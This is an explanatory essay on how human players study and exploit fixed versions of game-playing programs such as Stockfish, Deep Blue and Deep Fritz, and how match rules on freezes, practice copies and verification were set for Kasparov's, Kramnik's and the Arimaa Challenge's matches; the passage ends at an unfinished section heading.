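# Preparing for a match against a game-playing program: how fixed versions are studied, exploited and repaired

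## What changes when the opponent is a fixed program

A game-playing program is software that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. People have played public matches against such programs for decades, but in chess, humans have long been unable to compete on equal terms. According to the project FAQ for Stockfish, a free chess program, nobody can now reliably rate it on a human scale, because that would require a human who could draw and win at least a few games against it.

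People and much weaker programs still beat strong programs in some games, usually after studying one particular version. Studying helps because that version stays the same. Match rules may set a freeze, a date after which the developers may not change the program, or may change it only in listed ways. The match version is the exact program, settings and data that will play. A practice copy is a copy of the match version, or of something close to it, that the human side receives beforehand. Without a freeze, preparation loses much of its value because the developers can adjust the program between games, as they could when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

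### The parts of a program and how they fail

A chess program usually starts from an opening book, a store of moves that it plays without calculating. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Opening Book*, a good book steers the game towards the kind of middlegame the program plays best. But if the book contains a bad line, the program plays it without checking it.

When the program runs out of moves in its opening book, it starts to search. In the basic form that Stockfish's FAQ describes, it tries each of its own moves and each reply, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best score, assuming the opponent will answer as well as possible. A ply is one move by one player, so seeing a checkmate in five moves takes nine plies. Examining every move becomes hopeless at eight or perhaps ten plies, so programs discard most moves early. Stockfish 15.1, searching to a nominal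 depth of 50, considered about 1.5 moves per ply, where a typical position offers 20 to 40. As a result, it overlooks some short checkmates that a cruder program would find.

Every search also stops somewhere, and a program may waste material to push a loss beyond that point, which programmers call the horizon effect. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, describes an endgame he played against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of 1983. Friedel, playing White, could capture a knight at once but would then lose to Black's pawns, so he moved his king away and left the capture for later. The computer would have won easily by giving up the knight. Instead it gave up two pawns, because each sacrifice moved the loss of the knight past the last ply of its search, and without those pawns the game was a draw. The king move would make no sense against a person. It is an example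 of anti-computer play, in which moves are chosen to exploit a program's weaknesses rather than for being objectively best.

The scores in the search come from the evaluation, the program's numerical estimate of how good a position is. Programmers used to write it by hand, with terms for things like mobility and control of the centre. Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 and switched entirely to neural networks, according to the release notes on Lichess. Neural networks also evaluate some positions poorly. Version 16.1 added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, but the developers removed it in Stockfish 19, in 2026, and reported stronger play in positions where it had underperformed.

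Many move orders lead to the same position, so programs store earlier results in a table in memory, called a hash table, that identifies positions by short numerical keys. Regan's *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs* explains that there are far more legal positions than keys, so two positions can share a key, and the program may then use the wrong position's score. This error led Shredder 9.0 to give away a bishop and lose a tournament game in 2005. Regan reproduced the blunder, but only with a tiny table of 2 megabytes.

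The program's two smaller remaining parts are its endgame tables and its clock handling. Endgame tables hold the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left, and errors arise where the program connects them to its search. Stockfish 17.1 fixed one such error in 2025, involving wins that take longer than the fifty-move rule allows. Clock handling sets how long the program searches before each move, and the same release changed it to avoid losing games on time.

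Not every program has all these parts. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network whose main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes these outputs, which a tree search then uses. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind has built a chess network that reaches grandmaster level without any search. Such a network has no horizon, but it also can't correct a bad first judgement by calculating ahead.

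### Habits, blind spots and bugs

A habit is a choice the program makes repeatedly in similar positions, so an opponent can predict it. Robert Hyatt's chess program Crafty played more than 20,000 games a year on internet servers in the 1990s. Hyatt (1999) reports that many of its human opponents looked for a weak book line that Crafty kept following, played that opening over and over until they found a win, and then replayed the winning game many times.

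A blind spot is a kind of position that the program consistently misjudges although its code runs as intended. The standard example in chess is the fortress, a defence by the weaker side that the stronger side cannot break, however much material it has. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports a drawn game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built around a neural network, held a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation stayed above three pawns, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

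A bug is a programming error that makes a program behave in a way its developer did not intend. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, fixed a rare bug in how the program detects threefold repetition, the rule that allows a draw when the same position occurs three times.

The definitions don't separate every case cleanly. Shredder's lost bishop looks like a bug, and Regan classifies it as one, but many programmers knew that hash keys could collide and accepted the risk for speed. For someone preparing for a match, it is more useful to know how wide a range of positions a weakness affects. Editing one line of the opening book removes Crafty's habit, but the fortress problem affects a whole family of positions, and Stockfish 18's developers claim only that the program now evaluates fortresses significantly better.

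### Why a win can be repeated

A fixed program that loses to a prepared opening will keep playing the same way, whereas a human player would look for the mistake and avoid it in the next game. Ban (1998), in *What to do against a learner*, observed that chess programs behave more or less deterministically once they leave their books, especially at fixed time controls. He also passed on a rumour that MCPro 7.1's makers had run automatic games against rival programs and added them to its opening book, so that a rival with a small book, such as Hiarcs, would repeat a line it had already lost. Ban noted that the trick requires the same machine and time controls as the real competition, because otherwise the rival may leave the line.

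The other difference is the amount of evidence. A grandmaster has a limited number of published games, and an opponent can't get more on request, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it as often as they like from any position, including positions that would never come up in a normal game. In their attack on a Go program, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can give the victim's network any input and read the output, and that the victim's strategy stays fixed.

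*Approximate Exploitability* (2020), by Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, starts from the fact that a two-player game becomes a one-player problem once one side's strategy is fixed. The opponent is then part of the environment, with any randomness in its play treated as chance, so standard methods for finding good behaviour in an environment apply.

A program that updates itself from its results is not a fixed opponent. Hyatt wrote such a feature for Crafty, which adjusted its choice of openings according to how they had turned out. Fixing such a program requires freezing its learning file as well as its code.

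### What makes a program vary its moves

A memorised win works again only if the program repeats its side of the game. Several things can prevent that.

Ban judges that random choice from the opening book is the main source of variation in a program's play, and that a large book protects a program much better than a small one. Timing is the next source. Hyatt explains in *Deterministic chess algorithm* that a program will choose the same move with the same score if it searches the same number of positions from the same starting position, with everything else equal. In a match, the clock ends the search, so a slightly faster or slower run can end on a different move.

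Searching on several processors at once adds more variation. In *Parallel search*, Cardoso asked why his program's counts changed at every restart. Hyatt answered that this was normal, and that the score and occasionally the chosen move can change too. Programmers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. In *Stockfish randomicity*, a forum thread from 2023, a contributor called syzygy maintained that no parallel search can be both deterministic and efficient. In *Crafty 25.6 search stability*, Osterlund reports having written a deterministic parallel search that gains from two processor threads and slightly more from four, though probably nothing beyond that.

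The size of the memory table matters even with a single processor. According to syzygy, changing the size changes the moves. Regan demonstrates this with the chess program Toga II, which analysed one drawn position differently with a 64-megabyte table than with a 32-megabyte one. A practice copy on a home computer can therefore play differently from the match version on the organisers' machine, even when the two programs are byte-for-byte identical.

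Developers can also add variation on purpose. Ban recommended making small random changes to some evaluation terms before each move, or occasionally playing the second-best move when it is almost as good as the best. He guessed that this would hardly weaken the program.

A program that varies its moves without learning is still a fixed opponent. Its move probabilities are fixed, just as a deterministic program's moves are, and enough test games will reveal them. Variation protects well against an opponent who has memorised a line, but poorly against one who knows of a blind spot, because many different move orders lead to the same kind of position. Ban wrote in 1998 that an opponent who could work out that a program played endgames weakly, and knew how to exploit this, would still cause trouble, though he thought computers were a long way from doing so.

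### Ratings and the worst opponent

An Elo rating summarises a player's results as a number, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. The rating depends on the opponents and playing conditions behind those results, so ratings from separate pools of players are hard to compare.

The Computer Chess Rating Lists of 19 April 2026 rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444. These ratings predict how the two programs will do against others on the list. They don't measure whether someone could find a repeatable win against either program, for which game theory has a separate measure.

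Take a two-player zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(s, t) for the average score of strategy s against strategy t, where a strategy may include random choices. The value of the game, v, is the most that any strategy can guarantee itself on average. A best response to s, written b(s), is the strategy that scores highest against s, which in a zero-sum game is the one that makes u(s, t) as small as possible. The exploitability of s is then

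exploitability(s) = v − u(s, b(s)).

Timbers and colleagues use this one-sided form. When the two seats differ, as White and Black do in chess, the usual figure is an average over both. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the documentation of a software library for research on games, gives the averaged version.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and a win scores one point and a loss minus one. The table shows how an opponent does against it.

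| Opponent's choice | Wins | Losses | Opponent's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Random, one third each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Always answering with paper is the best response, because mixing the three choices only averages their results. The value of the game is 0, since a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent. The program's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 points a game.

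If the program enters a tournament with nine random players and one player who always throws scissors, it breaks even with the nine, beats the tenth, and finishes first on average. The random players finish behind it, even though nobody can exploit them. The program's rating depends on which opponents entered. Its exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet, which was not in this tournament.

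Among real programs too, the one with the better average result can lose more heavily to its worst opponent. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had 43 rock-paper-scissors programs play each other in matches of 1,000 throws. Phasenbott averaged 232 points a match against the field and Biopic averaged 196, but Phasenbott lost to its worst opponent by 112 points and Biopic by only 37. Programs can also lose by more than their results within the field suggest. On average across the 43 programs, the worst opponent in the field won by 316 points, while learning programs trained against each one separately won by 420.

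*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested programs from that year's computer poker competition and found that the second and third best were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

That result doesn't make folding every hand good poker, because exploitability doesn't measure how hard the best response is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose also measuring the effort an attacker needs, such as the amount of training. In a match, this effort often matters most, because the human side has a limited number of weeks to find the losing line.

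Nobody can calculate a program's exact exploitability in a large game. Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, and computing an exact best response would require going through all of them. A preparing player or an attacking program can only establish a lower bound. For example, Wang and colleagues built a program that beats KataGo by provoking blunders, though it loses to amateurs. KataGo is at least as exploitable as its losses to that program show. A team that searches for months and finds nothing has learned something about how hard an attack is to find, but it has not shown that the program is safe.

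## Match rules on access, freezing and permitted changes

A program is a fixed opponent only if its developers have agreed not to change it. Before a match, the organiser has to settle what the human side may see, when the freeze begins, what the developers may still change after it, who checks the program, and what the penalty is for a breach. In Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, IBM kept control of most of these matters. When Vladimir Kramnik played the commercial program Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006, the two sides put nearly all of them in writing.

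### What Kasparov could study in 1997

Kasparov had already beaten Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, then studied the program's play and won three of the other five, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, two computer scientists' report on the rematch (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). But those six games were a poor guide to the machine he met in 1997. IBM had remade the chess chips and doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions a second, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time since August 1996 on testing the program and developing its chess knowledge.

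Kasparov received no games played by the new machine. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, reported on a talk in which Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, explained why. Before the 1996 match, the team had almost nothing to hand over, because the chips arrived in January and the complete machine was assembled only two weeks before the first game. Before the rematch, the team had almost half a year, so lack of time was no longer the reason. Hsu said that the team judged Kasparov's requests by a "laughingstock" rule, under which IBM refused any request that people would have laughed at him for making of a human challenger. Hsu argued that no contender for the world title releases games in the six months before the match, so Kasparov could not have asked Viswanathan Anand, then number two in the world, for his practice games.

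Price told Hsu that this put Kasparov at a distinct disadvantage, because the team had designed Deep Blue's opening book around Kasparov's games. Hsu replied that Kasparov could study the games of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. Price asked whether a game that Deep Thought had lost to Fritz in 1995 would help. Hsu answered that Anand didn't play the way he had when he was younger either.

The comparison with Anand is weaker than Hsu made it sound. Anand would have kept his practice games private, but anyone could study his recent tournament games, and the 1997 Deep Blue had no such games. The most similar program that played in public was Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version that played exhibition games around the country.

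According to Hsu, Benjamin played most of his practice games against Deep Blue Junior. When he fell behind, he took back moves until the position was roughly level and tried something else, repeating this until he found a weakness and reached a winning position. He then explained the weakness to the programmers, who adjusted the evaluation until the program stopped playing the poor line. The machine therefore lost most of these games, and Price thought they might have revealed a lot more than ordinary games. Their value to Kasparov would have depended on how thorough the repairs were, which nobody outside IBM could test.

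Kasparov had no current Deep Blue games to study and no copy to practise against, so he prepared for computers in general. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he refused to believe Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, his Time magazine article after the match, Kasparov concluded that no special anti-computer strategy would have worked and that he simply had to play great chess.

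### What IBM could change during the match

The 1996 match had no freeze. IBM could replace any of the hardware or software at any time during play, according to the *Rules* of the International Computer Chess Association (ICCA), which oversaw the match and summarized the contract there for the audience. The only restriction was that IBM could not work inside the playing hall while it was Kasparov's turn to move. The operator, an IBM appointee who made the machine's moves on the board, could also offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the program.

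*Re: A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005), a chess forum post, reproduces the rules of the 1997 rematch. Clause 13 again let IBM replace hardware or software during play, under certain conditions. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, IBM's programmers and chess experts reprogrammed the machine between games.

It is less clear how far they went. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview after the 1996 match, the programmer Murray Campbell described the team as very conservative about changing the program between games. Such caution makes sense, since a change made overnight has had hardly any testing. But the right to make changes affected Kasparov even if IBM seldom used it. He couldn't count on a weakness from one game remaining in the next. And if the program suddenly played better, he couldn't tell whether the programmers had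 changed it or the new position suited it.

### The dispute over the logs

That uncertainty became an open dispute over the second game, which Deep Blue won with a quiet bishop move that Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find. After the third game, he publicly suggested that people might have chosen moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that any chess programmer could see the explanation. Deep Blue's first choice had been a queen move that won material, but its search then showed that Kasparov would get good play in return, so it spent about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, finding a better move.

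Kasparov asked for the printouts of the machine's calculations. The summary of the 1996 rules had required the operator to give the arbiter "a computer printout of the game" within an hour of the game's end. It didn't specify whether this meant the calculations or only the moves, and it didn't mention Kasparov as a recipient. In 1997 IBM's programmers agreed to seal each day's printouts but didn't promise that he would ever see them. Kasparov complained in Time that he still had not received the complete set.

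The logs would probably not have settled the argument. Some printouts reached outsiders, and Amir Ban, the chess programmer, read them as showing that Deep Blue had considered one important pawn capture for less than a second. When Price put this to Hsu, he called it ridiculous and said that Ban didn't know how to read the output. Hsu said the machine had been examining the capture in parallel with the queen move, but the capture reached the top of the list only when the program rejected the queen move at the last minute. He could not say why it had rejected it. The logs on disk were too basic to record what all the chess processors were doing, and the rules barred him from using the terminal during the game to find out.

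Rerunning the program would not have helped much either, because Deep Blue's parallel search did not always behave the same way twice, as Hsu told Scientific American. For such a machine, a log or a rerun could make human interference look more or less likely but could not rule it out. Ruling it out would have required an independent observer watching the terminal under rules both sides had agreed on beforehand.

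Kasparov's broader complaint was that IBM was at once player, organiser, arbitrator and sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat partly agreed. They noted that IBM paid all the supposedly impartial people at the match, which was bound to raise concerns, though they had no reason to doubt anyone's integrity. They also pointed out that the same arrangement hadn't bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that it was his own fault because he had accepted the conditions.

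For another match, Kasparov asked for the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral player or another computer, played with his representative present. He also asked for an organiser other than IBM. The request for logs was modest, since ten games would have shown him some of the program's habits but would not have let him test it on positions of his own.

### The 2006 rules on the copy and the freeze

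Kramnik got far more than that for his six-game match against Deep Fritz, which began on 25 November 2006. Under the rules reproduced in ChessPro's *Kramnik - Deep Fritz*, ChessBase, the Hamburg company that published Fritz, had to deliver the final match version to him and the arbiter by 1 October, so he had it for just under eight weeks before the match.

The freeze began on the same date. After it, ChessBase could only fix bugs, for which the rules gave "obvious crashes or obvious positional errors" as examples, and could not add positional knowledge. These provisions can conflict because a positional error, unlike a crash, may come from a gap in the program's knowledge, and repairing it usually means filling that gap. Suppose Kramnik's team had discovered in October that Fritz misjudged a certain type of fortress, and ChessBase had found the same flaw a week later. ChessBase could have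 called the repair a fix for an obvious error, Kramnik could have called it new knowledge, and the rules gave no test for deciding between them.

The rules did at least make a secret repair a breach. ChessBase had to describe each change in writing to Kramnik's team and the arbiter, and demonstrate its effect on a test position. It also guaranteed that no change would influence the program's general style or tactical strength. One test position can't establish that, because the developers pick it and the change may act differently in other positions. Kramnik's team had a better check. At any stage of the match, it could copy the engine (the program without its opening book) directly from the tournament machine, under the arbiter's supervision, and then run both copies on the positions it cared about.

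A practice copy is most useful on hardware similar to the match machine. ChessBase had to announce the machine's specifications by 1 October and install the match version on Kramnik's training computer if he asked. The organiser promised only its "best endeavours" to find him a similar machine.

ChessBase could withhold one setting from Kramnik, the exact size of the hash table, but had to tell the arbiter, who needed it to reproduce the program's calculations. The reason given in the rules was that the size doesn't influence playing style and only makes the choice of move slightly non-deterministic. That agrees with Regan's test of Toga II. Because of this non-determinism, Kramnik couldn't rely on a memorised game continuing move for move once Fritz had left its book.

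### Changing the opening book between games

ChessBase had slightly more freedom with the opening book. Between games it could change the weights that determined how often Fritz chose each move already in the book. It could also add up to 10 ply (five moves by each side) to the opening of the most recent game. The rules did not specify whether the 10-ply limit applied to a single continuation or to all new moves combined, which mattered if the developers wanted to prepare several answers.

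This exception deals with the simplest kind of repeated win. If Kramnik had won from a book line in one game, ChessBase could have made Fritz prefer a different line in the next, or extended the old one past the point where it went wrong. But ChessBase could not have added a new opening during the match after seeing which ones Kramnik avoided. A six-game match has five intervals between games, so ChessBase could have added at most five short extensions, each to a line just played.

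The developers gave these changes to the arbiter in confidence, and the arbiter entered them before the game while a member of the Fritz team stood by to help with the software. Kramnik could therefore know every line in the book without knowing which ones Fritz was now more likely to play.

Championships between programs allow more changes. Game AI Forum's *Games Championship Rules*, for the 13th International Computer Games Championship in 2008, covered programs that meet several times with the same colours. To stop a program from repeating a game, its operator could spend half an hour between rounds modifying its opening book, with no limit on the number of moves, or could make any first move for it. Both sides had this option, and no human player had spent weeks learning the old book. In a match against a person, the same half hour would let the developers discard much of what the person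 had prepared for.

### What Kramnik could see during play

While Fritz was playing from its opening book, Kramnik could see the book on a screen. For the current position, the screen showed each stored move with the number of grandmaster games that used it, their results and rating performance, and the weight Fritz gave the move. When Fritz began to calculate, the operator told the arbiter, who confirmed this on the playing machine and shut down the screen.

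Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, called letting Kramnik see Fritz's opening book during play a special concession. In the first game Fritz left its book after White's seventh move, and the organisers turned the monitor away. A few moves later the game transposed into a known position, and they turned it back. The display removed most of the value of a surprise in the opening, because Kramnik could see Fritz's stored replies before he chose his own move.

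Kramnik also received help in the endgame that no human opponent would give. Fritz could use endgame tables for positions with up to five pieces, kings included. When such a position arose, Fritz's operator had to tell Kramnik, in the arbiter's presence, whether it was won, lost or drawn. If it was drawn, the announcement counted as a draw offer.

Kramnik could also claim a draw earlier if he thought a position was clearly drawn. The operator then had to agree unless Fritz had demonstrably made progress during the previous ten moves, and the arbiter decided disputes. Kramnik lost five minutes or 10% of his remaining time, whichever was less, for a first rejected claim, and 25% for a second in the same game. The clause protected a tired human from holding a fortress for a hundred moves against a program that evaluated the position as winning, as Stockfish did against Leela Chess Zero.

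Only Kramnik could adjourn a game, after six hours or 56 moves. His team could then have spent the night analysing the position with a copy of the program he was playing, since the rules did not forbid it.

The 2006 rules required the Fritz team to give the arbiter and Kramnik's team a printout after each game with the program's evaluation, search depth, expected move and thinking time. Specifying the printout's contents and recipients addressed Kasparov's old complaint. The rules also covered replacing equipment, where the Deep Blue rules had left a large gap. If the Fritz machine could no longer deliver a legal move, the team could replace it only with an identically configured machine or one with one or two processors. The arbiter had to approve the replacement and could test it.

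### The Bahrain match and its test positions

Kramnik had first played Deep Fritz in Bahrain, in an eight-game match planned for 2001 but held in October 2002. Much of the Bonn agreement came from that match. The Chessprogramming wiki describes the early freeze and the practice copy as a concession to Kramnik, after Kasparov had to play an almost unknown machine.

In September 2001, a website associated with Kasparov published ten sceptical questions about the match conditions. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reposted the answers by the match director, Raymond Keene, and the rules commissioner, Eric Schiller. They confirmed that Kramnik's side had received a copy of the program and would soon get the final version. Between games, the ChessBase team could reweight existing lines and add up to ten ply to the book. The team was allowed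 the same changes in 2006.

The organisers planned to check the freeze by having the arbiter give the program a set of test positions. Its responses had to be consistent with tests before the match. If they weren't, the developers had to explain the difference to the satisfaction of the arbiter and Kramnik's team. The answers did not mention a penalty for failing to do so.

Keene and Schiller were less convincing on hardware. The sceptics had asked how Kramnik could prepare if his computer was slower than the eight-processor machine in Bahrain. The two officials replied that different machines should arrive at the same move, and that a slower one only needed more time. Hyatt and Hsu both explained that this isn't generally true of a parallel search. The arbiter's test has the same problem, because an unchanged program may answer a few positions differently on a second run. The rule therefore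 sensibly asked for "consistent" answers and left room for an explanation, but the arbiter had to decide how much difference was too much.

### How long Kramnik had the program

Accounts of how long Kramnik had access to the program before Bahrain range from one or two weeks to several months, mostly because they describe different things. According to the two officials, ChessBase sent the first copy to Kramnik's assistant Miguel Illescas in Barcelona in the first week of August 2001. Illescas was well informed because he had helped IBM test Deep Blue before the 1997 match.

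The attacks of 11 September then delayed the match by a year. ChessBase's 2002 report *Searching for Vladimir Kramnik* describes him spending two weeks at a remote hotel with the actual eight-processor match machine, the final version of the program and a team of grandmasters. A later ChessBase account mentions a week of practice against Fritz in the German town of Weiskirchen. The one or two weeks are therefore the length of a training stay, and the 2002 report doesn't show how long he had already had the software.

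According to the Chessprogramming wiki, ChessBase had to freeze the code several months before the match, and Kramnik received exactly this version. This is compatible with the training stay, but the wiki gives no date. Kramnik's side had some version of Fritz for about fourteen months before he played in Bahrain, and he had the match machine for a week or two. A freeze several months before the match is plausible for the final 2002 version, but there is little evidence for it.

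The 2006 match is better documented. Friedel recalls that Kramnik received the latest version "many months earlier", while the rules set 1 October as the deadline for the final match version, which guaranteed him eight weeks with it. Both can be true if ChessBase sent an earlier version first or delivered the final one before the deadline. In an interview from the week of the match, excerpted in ChessBase's *Kramnik: 'Fritz punishes you immediately'* (2006), Kramnik said he had found "a few tiny weaknesses".

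### Arimaa: no manual changes, but automatic learning

Arimaa is a two-player board game that Omar Syed designed to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play well. Starting in 2004, an annual match called the Arimaa Challenge offered $10,000 to the developer of the first program to beat a chosen human player before 2020. Syed wanted progress in software to decide the contest, so the programs ran on an ordinary computer costing no more than about $1,000.

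According to the 2004 rules on the Arimaa website, developers entered their programs in a public online game room. Each program had to play at least 20 rated games there against at least six different opponents. At least six of those games had to be against three or more humans other than its developers. The program had to play at full strength, so that a developer couldn't hide its abilities by making it move too quickly. The four highest-rated programs went on to a play-off, and their developers had to submit them by midnight on 4 January. From then until the match ended in February, nobody could modify a program by hand.

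On request, the program could still run between games to analyze the earlier ones and adjust its own play, as long as the process was automatic. The human player could also study the past games between sessions. A program that adjusted itself this way would no longer be a fixed opponent. A method that won the first game might not work in the second, and the patterns the program showed in the game room might be out of date by February.

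The main safeguard in Arimaa was that the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), formerly the ICCA, controlled the machine. It ran the program during the match, reviewed the logs if a dispute arose and could order a replay. But Omar and Aamir Syed, who set the rules, also had the right to choose the human player, and in 2004 Omar Syed played the match himself. Kasparov had objected to IBM holding several roles at once, and the Arimaa program's developers might have made a similar complaint about the human side.

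The public game room gave people experience against the programs, but until the submission deadline a developer could still change a program after any game. The organisers later exposed the candidate programs more directly by adding screening games against human players. The Arimaa event page for 2008 states that the top two finishers in the computer championship would compete for the right to play the Challenge. In 2015, David Wu's program Sharp qualified with a better record against people than its rival had. That year's Arimaa page also listed a $20 penalty for a developer who broke the qualifying rules or failed to upload a qualified program on time.

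The screening games let the organisers choose the program that did better against people, which was not necessarily the one that did better against other programs. They also let the human defenders see both candidates play before the match. Unlike Kramnik, the defenders had no private copy to test overnight. The developers could study the same public games and see any weakness the defenders exploited in them.

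### Checking that nobody has changed the program

None of these checks detects every change. The arbiter's test positions in Bahrain are quick to run and can show that a program has changed, but middlegame positions won't reveal a repair to an endgame rule. If the developers know the positions in advance, they can make the new version answer them as the old one did. The arbiter would do better to choose the positions privately and record the program's answers on the day of the freeze, along with the time and memory settings.

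After each game in Bonn, the arbiter checked the opening by trying to reproduce it on a computer with the program and book that ChessBase had originally delivered. The Fritz team had to explain any discrepancy to his satisfaction. Some discrepancies were to be expected because the team was allowed to reweight lines and add moves, and the arbiter could compare them with the changes he had entered himself. He could also compare the latest game's book with those from earlier games.

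If the arbiter found that the team had broken the opening-book rule, the penalty could include loss of the game. The clause on engine changes required notification and included ChessBase's guarantee, but it stated no penalty, although a secret change to the evaluation could harm Kramnik far more than five extra book moves. An organiser borrowing these rules should extend the penalty to breaches of the engine clause.

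The most direct way to check that nobody has rewritten the engine is to copy it from the match machine and compare the copy with the file that Kramnik received. The settings, opening book, endgame tables and any learning file are also part of the match version, so they have to be compared too.

The Arimaa rules for the 2005 computer championship required programs to be able to repeat whole games. Every program had to log its starting conditions at the beginning of the game and before each move, including its random seed (the number that determines its "random" choices). It also had to accept this log as input and play the same way again. A reviewer could then rerun a disputed game and look for the first move that differed. This is a much stronger check than reading a printout, which may be incomplete or, as with Deep Blue, hard to interpret. But developers have to make their programs repeatable,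 and a parallel search like Deep Blue's could not have met the requirement without extensive changes.

To catch copied programs, the 2008 computer championship required teams to show the tournament director a listing of all their game-related code on demand and to let him inspect the opening book. Such inspections could also help verify a freeze, if the official has the earlier code for comparison and someone competent to read it.

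| | Deep Blue, 1996–97 | Deep Fritz, Bahrain (2001 terms) | Deep Fritz, Bonn 2006 | Arimaa Challenge, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the human side saw beforehand | No games by the 1997 machine | Practice copy, then the final version | Final match version, about eight weeks before | Public games in the online game room |
| Freeze | None | On delivery of the final version | 1 October | On submission, by 4 January |
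| Changes allowed afterwards | Hardware and software, even during play | Book weights; up to 10 ply between games | Bug fixes; book weights; up to 10 ply on the last opening | Automatic learning only |
| Who checked, and how | Arbiter received a printout (1996 rules) | Arbiter, with test positions | Arbiter, by replaying openings and comparing books | ICGA ran the program and could review logs |
| Stated consequence of a breach | No freeze to breach | Explanation to arbiter and Kramnik's team | Possible loss of the game for a book violation | ICGA ruling; possible replay of a disputed game |

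### Whether a practice copy is fair

Sceptics of Kramnik's conditions made the opposite complaint to Kasparov's. In 2001 they asked what would stop Kramnik and his grandmaster assistants from finding hundreds of winning games at home and repeating eight of them in Bahrain. They had heard that amateurs rated around 2100, far below grandmaster level, could beat the best programs under similar conditions. They also wondered why ChessBase would agree to a match in which its program might be "massacred".

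Keene and Schiller answered that ChessBase could choose another line for each game, so the trick might work once but not in the other seven games. That is a good answer about memorised games, but it doesn't deal with blind spots, which a new opening-book weight won't repair. The two officials dismissed the danger as about as likely as a meteorite hitting the board. The match ended in a draw, so the access did not make it one-sided.

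The argument for giving the human a copy of the program is that the developers can otherwise prepare better than the human can. A world champion's tournament games are public, and the developers can search them for openings he handles badly, as the Deep Blue team did with Kasparov's. They can also hire grandmasters to test the program in private. Without a copy or the program's recent games, the human has no comparable way to prepare.

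A human player may have changed since playing the games that an opponent studies. In 1997 Kasparov played openings he had rarely used before, partly to avoid whatever IBM had prepared. In 2006 Kramnik said that he would not use the same strategy in all six games, and he refused to tell interviewers his plans because the Fritz programmers might read them. No rule can freeze a person as it can a program, or let the developers play a thousand test games against him. But changing can also hurt the player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov handicapped himself by choosing positions in which he had little experience.

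Hsu was right that a practice copy is more than any human challenger would give an opponent. He was less convincing when he treated the absence of recent games as normal, because human challengers reach a title match by playing in public. Kasparov's proposal of ten logged games would have come closest to the situation of two human players, who have each other's recent games but no private access to each other's thinking. The Bonn rules went well beyond that, giving Kramnik an advantage that ChessBase knowingly accepted.

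The Arimaa organisers reduced the asymmetry by keeping developers from learning early who the human player would be. They required the player's name by the same January deadline as the programs, but did not make it public until the play-offs were over. By then, the developers could no longer change their program by hand.

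## Studying a practice copy by hand in chess and Arimaa

Kramnik had a practice copy before both his matches against Deep Fritz. He drew the first in 2002 and lost the second in 2006. Studying a copy can show a player which positions the program handles badly, but the player still has to reach those positions in the match and play them without a serious mistake.

### From a first test to a reliable weakness

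The copy should run as it will in the match, with the same processors, memory settings and time per move. For his earliest tests, in the summer of 2001, Kramnik ran Fritz on just a notebook with a 600 MHz processor, as he recalls in ChessBase's *Vladimir Kramnik on Man vs Machine and world championships* (2002). He had it go through Deep Blue's 1997 games, and in almost every position it suggested moves he thought were better. A test like this gives an idea of a program's strength and style, but it can't show what the program will play on eight processors. Kramnik said he would settle his strategy only after receiving the final version.

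The player then needs many trials. A whole game at match speed takes hours, so starting from chosen positions is quicker. After the Bahrain match, Kramnik told the journalist Mig Greengard that he had played some rapid games but had mostly set up positions and played on for about 20 moves to see whether Fritz handled them well. However, twenty moves don't show whether the player can go on to win, and in a rapid game the program has less time to search than it would in the match.

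For each trial, the player should record the starting position, the settings, the moves, and the program's evaluation and search depth at each move. The evaluation is usually the most informative entry, because a single bad move may be an accident, but a program that scores a losing position as even will probably keep misplaying similar positions.

When a player suspects a weakness, he repeats the trial and changes one thing at a time, such as the thinking time, the hash table size, the move order or the placement of a single pawn. If he changes two at once and the program stops making the mistake, he won't know which change mattered. He keeps only the weaknesses that also appear in new games.

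Most of what a player can reuse from practice will be types of position, because small variations in the program's play make exact sequences of moves unreliable. Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase expected these variations to rule out move-by-move preparation for the match in Bahrain.

In the 1990s, developers of commercial programs could prepare against each other more easily, because they could buy a rival's program and automate the trials. The makers of MCPro 7.1 were rumoured to have done this.

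### A bait that works 18 times in 20

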